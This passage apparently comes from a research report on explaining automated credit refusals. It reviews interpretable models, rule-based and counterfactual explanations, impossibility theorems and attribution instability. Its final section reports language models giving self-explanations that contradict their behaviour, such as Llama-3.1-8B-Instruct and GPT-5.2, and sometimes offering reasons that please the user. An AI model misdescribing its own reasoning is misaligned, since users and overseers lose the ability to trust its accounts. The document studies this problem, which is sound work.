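The gap depends heavily on the data and on which interpretable model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.015 on one dataset but by more than 0.4 on three others. A new interpretable neural network came within 0.02 of XGBoost, or beat it, on six of the seven.

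The black boxes have since improved. In the November 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods, the best model won about 95 per cent of its comparisons. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. Interpretable versions are also appearing. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents one that predicts from a weighted average of known cases, with weights that the user can inspect. Over 55 datasets, its accuracy was 82.87 per cent, compared with 83.05 per cent for the opaque model it was based on. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but a neural network still determines how similar two borrowers are, so Rudin might not accept the model as interpretable.

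Rudin is right that a trade-off is not inevitable, but a lender cannot assume that an interpretable model will avoid one, so it has to test several on its own data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared seven interpretable classification methods, but no black boxes, on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking among the seven. It also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

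Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise. She thinks the bigger obstacle is that companies make money by selling secret models, and that only regulation can remove it. She suggests two rules. The stricter would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The mixed evidence favours the weaker rule, because that rule would reveal the size of the accuracy gap in each case. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends that developers start with simple models and measure what a more complex one adds.

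### How to find a rule without exceptions

A refused applicant needs an explanation shorter than ten groups of features. The FICO model can list the factors that added most to the risk, but this list may be a poor explanation. For one applicant with a risk of 95.2 per cent, the four factors included both an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less, although the first implies the second.

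A list of factors can also fit people who got the loan. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, wanted reasons that no earlier case could contradict. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, set out a method for finding them:

1. Turn the data into yes-or-no conditions, such as "income below £45,000", and keep the ones that the applicant meets.
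2. List everyone in the records who received the opposite prediction.
3. For each condition, note which people on the list fail it.
4. Choose the smallest set of conditions such that everyone on the list fails at least one.

Suppose the lender's records contain two accepted applicants. One earns £60,000 and owes £20,000, and the other earns £30,000 and owes £5,000. The first has debt above £12,000 and the second has income below £45,000, so neither condition alone guarantees a refusal. The shortest rule for the refused applicant therefore needs both conditions, and nobody in the records who meets both got a loan.

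Step 4 is an instance of the set cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. Written as a formula, it is

$$\min\sum_p b_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_p b_p\,\mathbf 1[x_{i,p}=0]\ge 1\ \text{ for every person } i \text{ on the list}$$

Here b_p is 1 if the rule includes condition p and 0 otherwise, and x_{i,p} = 0 means person i fails condition p. The sums run over the conditions the applicant meets. The problem is hard in the worst case, but on the FICO data Rudin and Shaposhnik usually solved it in less than 15 seconds per applicant.

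For one person in the FICO data, the method produced a rule with two conditions: an external risk estimate of 63 or less, and a revolving balance of at least 73 per cent of the credit limit. Chen and colleagues report that 700 people, about 7 per cent of the dataset, met both conditions, and that the model predicted a high risk of default for all of them. Such a rule has perfect sufficiency on the recorded data by the measure of Dasgupta and colleagues.

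But the rule describes a pattern in the predictions, not how the model made them. Chen and colleagues state that such rules "do not explain the global model's computations". Rudin and Shaposhnik call them "summary-explanations" for this reason. They point out that a rule about short credit histories can be true even if the model doesn't use the length of a person's credit history.

A rule without exceptions can therefore be as misleading about the model as the rule about race in Rudin's example. Anyone who wants to know what the model does still has to look at the model itself, so the rules make most sense when the model is interpretable.

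The rules also describe the model's predictions, not what borrowers went on to do. The system that Chen and colleagues built supports a rule by showing five similar past cases that also meet it. In their example, the model predicted a high risk for all five, though one of the borrowers had kept up with the payments.

The applicant may not learn much from the 700-person rule either, because its first condition explains a bad score with another bad score from an outside source.

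### Length, coverage and strictness

The shortest rule may cover very few people, which makes it less convincing. A rule that applies only to the applicant and two others is hardly better than "we refused you because of your exact figures". The method therefore has a second stage, which looks for the rule that covers the most people without exceeding a given length. On the FICO data, allowing longer rules had this effect:

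| Search | Average number of conditions | Rules that cover fewer than 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Any shortest rule | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Widest rule of the shortest length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Widest rule with one more condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Widest rule with two more conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

The longer rules can cover more people because they contain different conditions from the shorter ones. Adding a condition to an existing rule can only shrink its coverage, but replacing two strict conditions with three or four looser ones might increase coverage while still excluding everyone with the opposite prediction.

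The other way to widen a rule is to allow exceptions. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, call a rule q-consistent if at least a share q of the people it covers received the applicant's prediction:

$$\frac{\text{people covered who received the same prediction}}{\text{all people covered}}\ge q$$

With q = 1, this is the strict rule without exceptions. With q = 0.95, it resembles an anchor, except that the share is calculated from real records rather than from sample cases that the method generates.

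In one paper's example, 594 people had an external risk estimate of 63 or less and an average account age of 48 months or less, and the model predicted default for over 86 per cent of them. The figures are uncertain because the paper also says that the model predicted default for all 594 and, elsewhere, that 2,000 people met both conditions. If the 86 per cent figure is correct, the model predicted that as many as 83 people who met both conditions would not default. Each would be a counterexample to the explanation in a letter that gave an applicant those two reasons without the percentage.

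Rules that allow exceptions cover many more people. With records on 1,000 people and a limit of four conditions, strict rules covered an average of 30 people, while rules with q = 0.85 covered 156. But rules with exceptions take much longer to find, and with 4,000 records or more, the search did not finish within two hours. Peng and colleagues developed a faster method that took about four seconds on 10,000 records. Its rules covered 962 people on average, but only 77 per cent of those people had received the same prediction as the applicant.

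Strict rules covered far more people in Rudin and Shaposhnik's experiments than in Peng and colleagues', with an average of 778 people per rule. One reason is probably that Peng and colleagues used a type of average that a few very wide rules cannot dominate. Rudin and Shaposhnik also report that one rule in ten covered 17 people or fewer, which means many applicants would get a rule supported by far fewer people than the one in the 700-person example.

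### Why a rule can fail on a new applicant

A rule can hold for everyone in the records and still fail for the next person who applies. Suppose a rule is wrong for one in ten of the people it could apply to. If it covers only ten people in the records, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them is an exception. If it covers 700, the chance is practically zero. This calculation understates the risk for a narrow rule, because the method searches many possible rules and picks one because it has no recorded exceptions.

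Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, therefore set a stricter standard. They require a rule to hold for every combination of feature values, whether or not anyone in the records has it. Nobody can check all the combinations, since their number grows exponentially with the number of features, so Geng and colleagues use a program that searches for counterfactuals. A rule that everyone who meets certain conditions will be refused is false if even one case that meets them all is accepted.

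Their method starts with a provisional rule and asks the program for accepted cases that satisfy it. It then adds conditions that exclude those cases, and repeats the search until the program finds no more. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a refused customer who is 50, has four open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The provisional rule is "aged 50 or under, with at least four accounts". The program finds two people who satisfy it but would get the loan:

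- one with an income of 900 and five accounts
- one with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000

The condition "income of 500 or less" excludes both. If the program finds no further exceptions, the customer learns that the lender refuses everyone aged 50 or under who has at least four accounts and an income of 500 or less.

The method sets a rule's limits at the customer's own figures, which can make the rule narrower than necessary. For the refused applicant in this report's example, it would give the rule "income of £30,000 or less and debt of £20,000 or more", although the toy model also refuses people with an income of £44,000 and a debt of £13,000.

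### How the methods compare

Geng and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial models that were themselves rules, so the correct answer was known. When the hidden rule had six conditions, two versions of the counterfactual-based method always recovered it exactly. Only 7.8 per cent of the anchors and 1.3 per cent of the set-cover rules held for every possible case.

They then explained 10,000 predictions made by a decision tree on the Adult census data. In this test, 87.0 per cent of the anchors and 97.4 per cent of the set-cover rules had at least one exception. The two versions of the new method had none, but they did worse on neural networks. On the FICO data, 9 per cent of the rules from one version and 1 per cent from the other had exceptions. On a large set of Yelp reviews, the figures were 16 and 23 per cent.

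Neither of the older methods is designed to produce rules that hold for every possible case. Anchors allow some exceptions, and the set-cover method guarantees only that a rule holds for the recorded cases. In the test, a rule failed if it had a single exception, however rare or unrealistic. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to determine which combinations of features are realistic. The 97.4 per cent therefore does not measure the chance that a rule will fail for the next real applicant, which may be much lower.

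The comparison on real data is also biased towards the new method, because the same counterfactual program helped to build that method's rules and then tested every method's rules. Any exception the program finds proves that a rule fails, but it can miss exceptions, so the failure rates for all the methods are minimums. When testing the new method's rules, it may miss the same exceptions that it missed when helping to build them. The test with artificial models does not have this problem, and the new method clearly did best in it.

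The set-cover method needs only a file of past applications and predictions, so an auditor could use it without access to the lender's model. The counterfactual-based method has to run the model many times. It also assumes the model will not change, so a lender that retrains its model has to check the rules again.

A lender that wants rules guaranteed to hold for every possible applicant can use a decision tree as its model. On the FICO data, the decision tree was less accurate than the model Rudin's team built, at 71.2 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent.

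## The view that complex models cannot be explained reliably case by case

A lender whose model is a small decision tree can give every refused applicant a rule without exceptions. Some researchers think that for much more complex models, explanations of single decisions are unreliable however carefully the lender chooses its explanation tool, and they have proved theorems that support this view. Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation of one decision may reveal nothing certain about how a complex model treats anyone else. Another theorem shows that when features are correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, no complete ranking of them can both describe the model and stay the same after retraining. Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold for real lenders.

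### What an explanation adds to a decision

An applicant who reads "if you had earned £45,000, we would have offered you the loan" will naturally assume that £46,000 would also have been enough. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation justifies such a conclusion. They require the explanation to give the applicant information about the model that the refusal alone did not.

Let F be the set of all functions the model could be, given what the applicant already knows about it. The applicant may know, for instance, that the model is a decision tree. The estimated risk of 0.70 narrows F to the functions that give this applicant 0.70. The explanation then narrows it to the functions for which the same explanation would also be correct. In symbols, with x₀ for the applicant and f for the lender's model:

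$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ f\text{'s explanation at }x_0\text{ is also correct for }g\}$$

Ruling out a few functions is not enough, because the ones that remain may behave in all the same ways. The definition therefore uses a random sample S of other applicants. It compares the sets of outputs that the functions could give these people before and after the explanation. An explanation is informative if it has some chance of reducing the possibilities:

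$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

This is a low bar, though a letter that only repeats the estimated risk does not meet it. An explanation need only establish how the model behaves in a tiny region around the applicant, as long as other applicants could fall in that region.

The counterfactual about £45,000 can fail too. Suppose the applicant knows only that the estimated risk varies continuously with income and debt. Whatever risks we assign to 1,000 other applicants chosen at random, some continuous function gives them those risks, gives the applicant 0.70, and falls below 0.50 at an income of £45,000. The letter therefore rules out no combination of decisions about those 1,000 people. The applicant learns what the decision would be at exactly £45,000 with their current debt, but the lender might still refuse someone with an income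 of £45,010.

### The theorems for the common methods

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation. In the table, a "smooth" function is one that has a slope everywhere.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with a limit on the slope | Smooth functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
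| SHAP scores | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or functions with a known limit on the slope if the lender also reports the risk at the counterfactual |
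| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The proof for gradients changes the function's slope at the applicant's own figures, within a region too small to contain anyone in the sample. The proof for SHAP is less obvious, because SHAP scores depend on much more of the model's behaviour. They depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of exactly £30,000. If all features vary continuously, nobody in a random sample shares such a value. A tree of unlimited depth can then put each sampled person in a separate tiny leaf and give that leaf any output, without changing the applicant's scores.

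The SHAP result holds even for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, provided the curves can have any number of steps. SHAP measures each curve's contribution exactly in such models, but the contribution of an income of £30,000 does not determine the contribution of an income of £30,100.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules cover separate regions. So even if applicants pooled their letters, they still couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions about other people.

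The right-hand column shows what a lender could add. Suppose a smoother model than the toy one gives the applicant a risk of 0.70 at £30,000 and 0.43 at £45,000, and the lender guarantees that the risk never changes by more than 0.02 for each £1,000 of income. The risk must then stay at or below 0.50 for anyone with the same debt and an income between £41,500 and £48,500, so the applicant knows that any income in that range would have been enough. The guarantee helps only if the lender tells the applicant about it, because the applicant cannot work it out from the counterfactual.

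Anchors without exceptions need no such guarantee and are informative even for trees of unlimited depth. This supports Rudin and Shaposhnik's preference for strict rules. However, the theorem requires a rule that holds for practically everyone who could meet its conditions, and their method checks only the people in the dataset.

### How far these theorems reach

Under the definition, an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.95, and 20 randomly chosen new applicants meet its conditions. The lender will refuse 19 of them on average, and the chance that it approves all 20 is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. Most people would find this anchor very informative, but the definition classes it as uninformative because some function with the same precision approves all 20. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with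 high probability to future research.

The credit study by Blattner and Spiess provides evidence of this weaker kind. Reasons taken from raw SHAP scores indicated whom the complex models would refuse far better than random features did. But the researchers found this by testing the models, and an applicant who receives only a letter cannot tell whether the lender's tool would pass such a test.

The proofs also assume that the data have a density, which means roughly that every feature varies continuously. Many credit features are counts, such as the number of late payments, and thousands of applicants share the value zero. The SHAP theorem as stated does not cover such features.

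The positive results also have limits. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and the proof for trees of limited depth uses a sample with more people than the tree has leaves. For a tree of depth 3, nine people are enough. But 400 boosted trees of depth 6 can amount to a single tree with 2,400 levels and more than 10⁷²² leaves. An applicant who knew this depth limit would have an "informative" explanation in the technical sense, though the sample in the proof would be far larger than any real population. The definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals, and Günther and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging or exploring data, where a wrong conclusion does less harm.

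### Whether some decisions have no understandable explanation

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that assesses mortgage applicants using 100 features. An explanation that listed every feature and weight would be useless to the applicant. One that named only the two most important features would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the network might have decided differently based on those two alone.

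Rudin presents a similar dilemma, and the reply is again that a statement about one decision can be true even if it leaves out most of the model. Yampolskiy excludes such statements by requiring an explanation to keep all the information relevant to the decision.

He supports the claim with a fact about data compression. There are 2^N different files of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter files, so no method can shorten every file without losing information. Some possible models therefore have no description shorter than themselves. But the argument does not show that a lender's model is one of them. Even if it is, a single refusal could still have a short reason, because explaining it doesn't require describing the whole model.

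The paper also draws on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved within a given formal system. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this matching may not preserve the decisions' meaning. The argument also has little relevance to why a program refused a loan, because the record of the program's calculation is always a complete answer, even if nobody can follow it.

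Yampolskiy's point about human limits is stronger. People could in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree and read each line without understanding the whole. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar situations, and he accepts that narrow systems with restricted tasks can be explainable. For lending, his argument supports a trade-off between how complete an explanation is and how short it is, but it doesn't show that every explanation short enough to read is false.

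He also argues that a system will make worse decisions if it is limited to those it can explain. That is not always true in lending, since the model Rudin's team built for the FICO data was as accurate as the black-box models.

### Why retraining can change the reasons

Even when a method describes each model correctly, its explanations may not survive the next version of the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine rankings of features by importance. They consider three properties:

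- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- A stable ranking stays the same for every model that the same training process could produce.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose a lender trains two equally good models. Model A relies more on income, and model B relies more on the ratio of debt to income. The proof that no ranking can have all three properties takes four steps:

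1. Assume that some ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features first. Suppose this is income.
3. Because it is stable, it puts income first for model B as well.
4. Model B relies more on the ratio, so a faithful ranking has to put the ratio first. This contradicts step 3.

If the ranking puts the ratio first in step 2, model A produces the same contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean. They state the theorem for importance across a whole dataset, but the same four steps apply to one applicant's scores if the two models order that applicant's reasons differently.

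Tonekaboni and colleagues want explanations to stay the same when a model is rebuilt. But whenever the new model ranks the features differently, a faithful explanation has to change too.

The proof depends entirely on the existence of two models like A and B. Researchers call having many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect. Caraker and colleagues argue that such opposite pairs are unavoidable when two correlated features play interchangeable roles and training involves chance. Each feature should then come first in half of the training runs. But correlation alone does not make features interchangeable, because one of them may predict default much better. The paper's simulations give conflicting results on how large this difference must be to keep the order stable. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order changed 48 per cent of the time in one simulation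 and never in another.

For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly a single model treats two equally useful features. The first tree happens to pick one of them and uses up the information they share. Later trees find only the remainder in the other feature, a share of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. If importance is proportional to how often the trees use a feature, the ratio at a correlation of 0.8 is

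$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{1}{1-0.64}\approx 2.8$$

In a model with 100 one-split trees, about 74 would use the first feature and 26 the second. After retraining, the numbers could be reversed, although nothing about the borrowers had changed.

The measured imbalance was usually much smaller than the formula predicts. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, while the ratios in experiments ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction. The impossibility proof does not use the formula, since even a small imbalance is enough to reverse a ranking.

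### How often rankings change in practice

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable.

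One unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to fail, so datasets with more features have more chances to fail. The share that failed was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest. Caraker and colleagues consider 68 per cent a cautious estimate, because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But so small a sample can also make a pair look less stable than it is. A pair whose order changes in only 5 per cent of models has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would cross it 98 per cent of the time. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68 per cent. The survey also ranks features across whole datasets, so it provides little evidence about refusal letters, which concern individual cases.

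A simulation of 10,000 loan applications used 25 models and eight features, five of which were correlated kinds of income such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason given depended on the model. The most common change was between salary and bonus. The problem need not be this large, since a lender that grouped all five as "income" could have given many of these applicants the same reason whichever model it used.

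By contrast, in real data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations of at least about 0.5, and none was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important in the models, so it consistently ranked above credit history. A lender therefore has to retrain its own model several times to find out whether its feature rankings are unstable.

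A test of whether explanations stay consistent when a model is retrained has to vary something between training runs, such as the data sample. The boosted-tree software Caraker and colleagues used produced identical models every time when the data stayed the same and rows and features were not randomly sampled. Training on different samples of the data changed the feature rankings, even with the same random seed. A lender could therefore see repeatable explanations for months and then find that the leading reasons change when it updates its data.

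### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose to give up complete rankings. The lender trains M models, usually at least 25, calculates the SHAP importance of each feature in every model, and averages the results. It then tests whether two features differ reliably:

$$Z=\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt M}$$

Here d̄ is the average difference in importance between the two features, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across the models. If Z is below 1.96, the lender reports a tie. A refusal letter might then name income and the debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons.

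Averaging does make rankings more stable. In one simulation, single models disagreed about the order of related features in 16 to 19 per cent of comparisons, and averages of 25 models disagreed in 3 to 4 per cent. But 25 models are not always enough. For a 5 per cent chance of a reversed order, the required number is about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true average difference in importance and σ is its standard deviation across models. If the difference is a third of the standard deviation, about 25 models will do. For two closely related tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset it was only 0.15 of the standard deviation, which calls for about 120. Averages of 25 models still disagreed about this pair 30 per cent of the time. The paper reports no disagreement for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was probably just one such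 average.

Grouping related features avoids much of this work, because the instability is mainly within groups. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, features changed places in 48 per cent of comparisons within a group and in fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons between groups. The theorem does not rule out a stable and faithful ranking of whole groups.

A more serious objection to averaging is that the average may not describe the model used to refuse the applicant. Suppose the applicant's SHAP scores under the lender's model are 0.32 for income and 0.08 for debt. Averaged over that model and 24 others, which may never have been used on a real applicant, both scores are 0.20, so the letter presents income and debt as equally important. But in the lender's model, income counted four times as much as debt.

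Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a type of model generally learns. For debugging a model in use, they recommend showing its own scores with a warning that they may be unstable. But they also describe the averaged reasons as suitable for US refusal notices. That is doubtful, because such notices must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The Court of Justice similarly requires an account of what the company "actually applied".

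A lender could answer the objection by basing its decisions on the average prediction of all 25 models. SHAP scores are linear, so averaging an applicant's 25 sets of scores gives exactly the averaged model's scores, provided every set uses the same comparison group. The lender would have to keep the plus and minus signs when averaging, whereas the published method averages absolute values. It would also have to run and maintain 25 models instead of one, and could no longer use a single model that its staff can read.

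### Contesting a refusal

A rejected applicant may use an explanation to work out what to change before applying again, or to argue that the decision was wrong. Feature scores are an unreliable guide to what would change the outcome. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scores that, like SHAP's, are linear and add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It proves that for neural networks and other fairly flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves near a case or what would reverse its decision.

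The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but doesn't show that it is common. Bilodeau and colleagues add that running the model repeatedly can work better once someone has defined the question precisely. For example, the lender can check whether a higher income would have helped by running the model again with that income.

Arguing that the refusal was wrong requires a different kind of evidence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways in which a refusal can fail by the lender's own standards. Suppose the lender accepts default risks of up to 50 per cent. If 45 per cent of people with the applicant's true figures default, the refusal is a mistake given those figures. If 70 per cent default, the refusal follows the lender's policy, but it is still wrong about this applicant if they would have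 repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues show that the usual explanations prove neither kind of error, even when the applicant has sound expectations about how lending should work:

- A counterfactual may show that the lender would approve someone almost identical. If the two people should get the same decision, one decision is wrong, but it could be the approval.
- LIME may show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. If that is implausible, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision.
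- An anchor may give a reason for refusal that also covers people who clearly ought to get a loan. The lender is then treating some of those people wrongly, but the applicant may not be one of them.

Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could accept all three points and still uphold the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore identify three kinds of evidence about the applicant's own case.

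The first is disagreement between equally good models. If 14 of 20 such models refuse the applicant and 6 approve, either 14 or 6 of them must be wrong about what the applicant's figures warrant, so at least 30 per cent are wrong. The estimate is this minimum, which is always the smaller of the two shares. Freiesleben and colleagues regard such disagreement as a basis for contesting the decision. It shows that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, but not that the lender should have approved the loan.

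The second is incorrect data. If the lender recorded an income of £30,000 and the applicant can prove it was £45,000, rerunning the model with the correct figure shows whether the error affected the result. This is the clearest case for reversing a refusal, because a lender that relies on its model can hardly reject the corrected result. An explanation reveals such a mistake only if it mentions the wrong figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes the related point that errors sometimes originate outside the model's internal logic.

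*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that when a person makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how that person used the model's recommendation.

The third kind is relevant information that the model has no input for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Even if the refusal was right given the recorded features, it may be wrong once the lender takes the contract into account. The applicant has to persuade the lender, because rerunning the model would not account for the contract.

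Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence when a decision is fully automated. The right to express a point of view supports letting applicants submit new information, and the duty to correct inaccurate data supports letting them see the figures the lender used. They also think applicants should be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs. The Court of Justice has suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result, which lends support to this view.

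The case for a right to know how other models would have decided is weaker. It relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and of a recital under which companies should minimise errors. Such a right would also require a lender to train several equally good models, including some it never intended to use.

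## The view that language models can explain themselves in words

An applicant who cannot make sense of a list of SHAP scores has to find someone to interpret it. If the lender's model were a language model, which takes in and produces text, the applicant could ask it why it refused the loan and, if it answered "too much debt", ask what that meant. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defends such self-explanations because they are easy to obtain, can express more than a list of scores and allow follow-up questions. For example, a sentence can state that debt counts against someone only when their income is low, which LIME's linear formula cannot express. A self-explanation comes from the model that made the decision, whereas a language model's summary of SHAP scores reports the result of a separate calculation.

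But a model can give a reason in one case and act against it in another. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. When a user then asked for an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers, it complied. Pres and colleagues point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately. A model can therefore learn to describe its behaviour plausibly without learning to make the description match what it does.

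*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further grounds for doubt. Asking for an explanation may change the decision, and models sometimes produce misleading reasons that please the user. A model can also give different answers and reasons when run twice on the same input.

Supporters reply that people can check a reason without looking inside the model. If the reason accurately describes how the model decides, it should help them predict what the model will do next.

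### Testing an explanation by prediction

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test for explanations in free text. They call the property counterfactual simulatability, which means that the explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed versions of the question. Suppose a language model refuses the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, and gives the reason "we do not lend to people who owe more than half their annual income". The test has five steps:

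1. A reader studies the application, the decision and the explanation.
2. A tester changes the application, for example to an income of £60,000 and a debt of £35,000.
3. The reader predicts the new decision. This applicant also owes more than half a year's income, so the reader predicts a refusal. If the explanation did not settle the case, the tester would leave it out.
4. The tester gives the changed application to the model.
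5. The tester compares the model's decision with the prediction.

If an explanation leads the reader to expect that the model will refuse a second loan, and the model approves it, the explanation has misled the reader, however sensible it sounded. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that are correct over many changed cases. It is close to sufficiency, except that a reader judges whether the reason applies. A second measure, generality, is how varied the cases are in which the explanation lets the reader predict the model's decision. A reason that covered only people who earn exactly £30,000 and owe exactly £20,000 could be perfectly precise but would have almost no generality.

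In one real example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because bacon is pork, which people in Morocco do not commonly eat. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find.

The question came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. People who read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could predict the model's answers to only about 59 per cent of follow-up questions, because the explanations did not settle the rest. About 80 per cent of their predictions were correct, a measure called precision. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how convincing people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not improve precision.

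The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how often people would have been right without the explanations. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions is right half the time.

### Results for newer models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best available at the end of 2025. The models answered questions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained their answers. The changed questions came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers and predicted each new answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations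 achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here a is the share of correct predictions. If the readers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gains also varied by subject, averaging 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of people.

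Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so GPT-5.2 cannot have based its choices on that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

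In the income task, a badly misleading explanation was about one and a half times as likely when the person's level of education had been changed, but no more likely when their sex, race or age had been changed. These results do not suggest that the explanations usually concealed prejudice.

Chance was not the main problem either. No explanation can predict an answer that varies from one run to the next, so Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to measure how much this variation limited the scores. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a perfect reader could have reached a gain of 78 per cent, while the real readers reached 36 per cent.

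### Whether a model knows its own reasons

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped the readers as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell for every family of models, most for the GPT-5 family, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They conclude that models have some knowledge of their own reasons that an outsider lacks.

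This advantage is small. In the same figures, the other model's explanation achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain from the self-explanation across the five families, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that other capable models share. An applicant who asked an unrelated chatbot to explain the refusal might learn nearly as much about how the lender's model would treat similar cases.

A model can also give a counterfactual explanation in its own words, by naming a change that would reverse its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size went with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of suggested changes that reversed the answer. In Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, by contrast, size helped within two families of open models, but there was no clear trend among the commercial ones.

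### Training models to keep to their reasons

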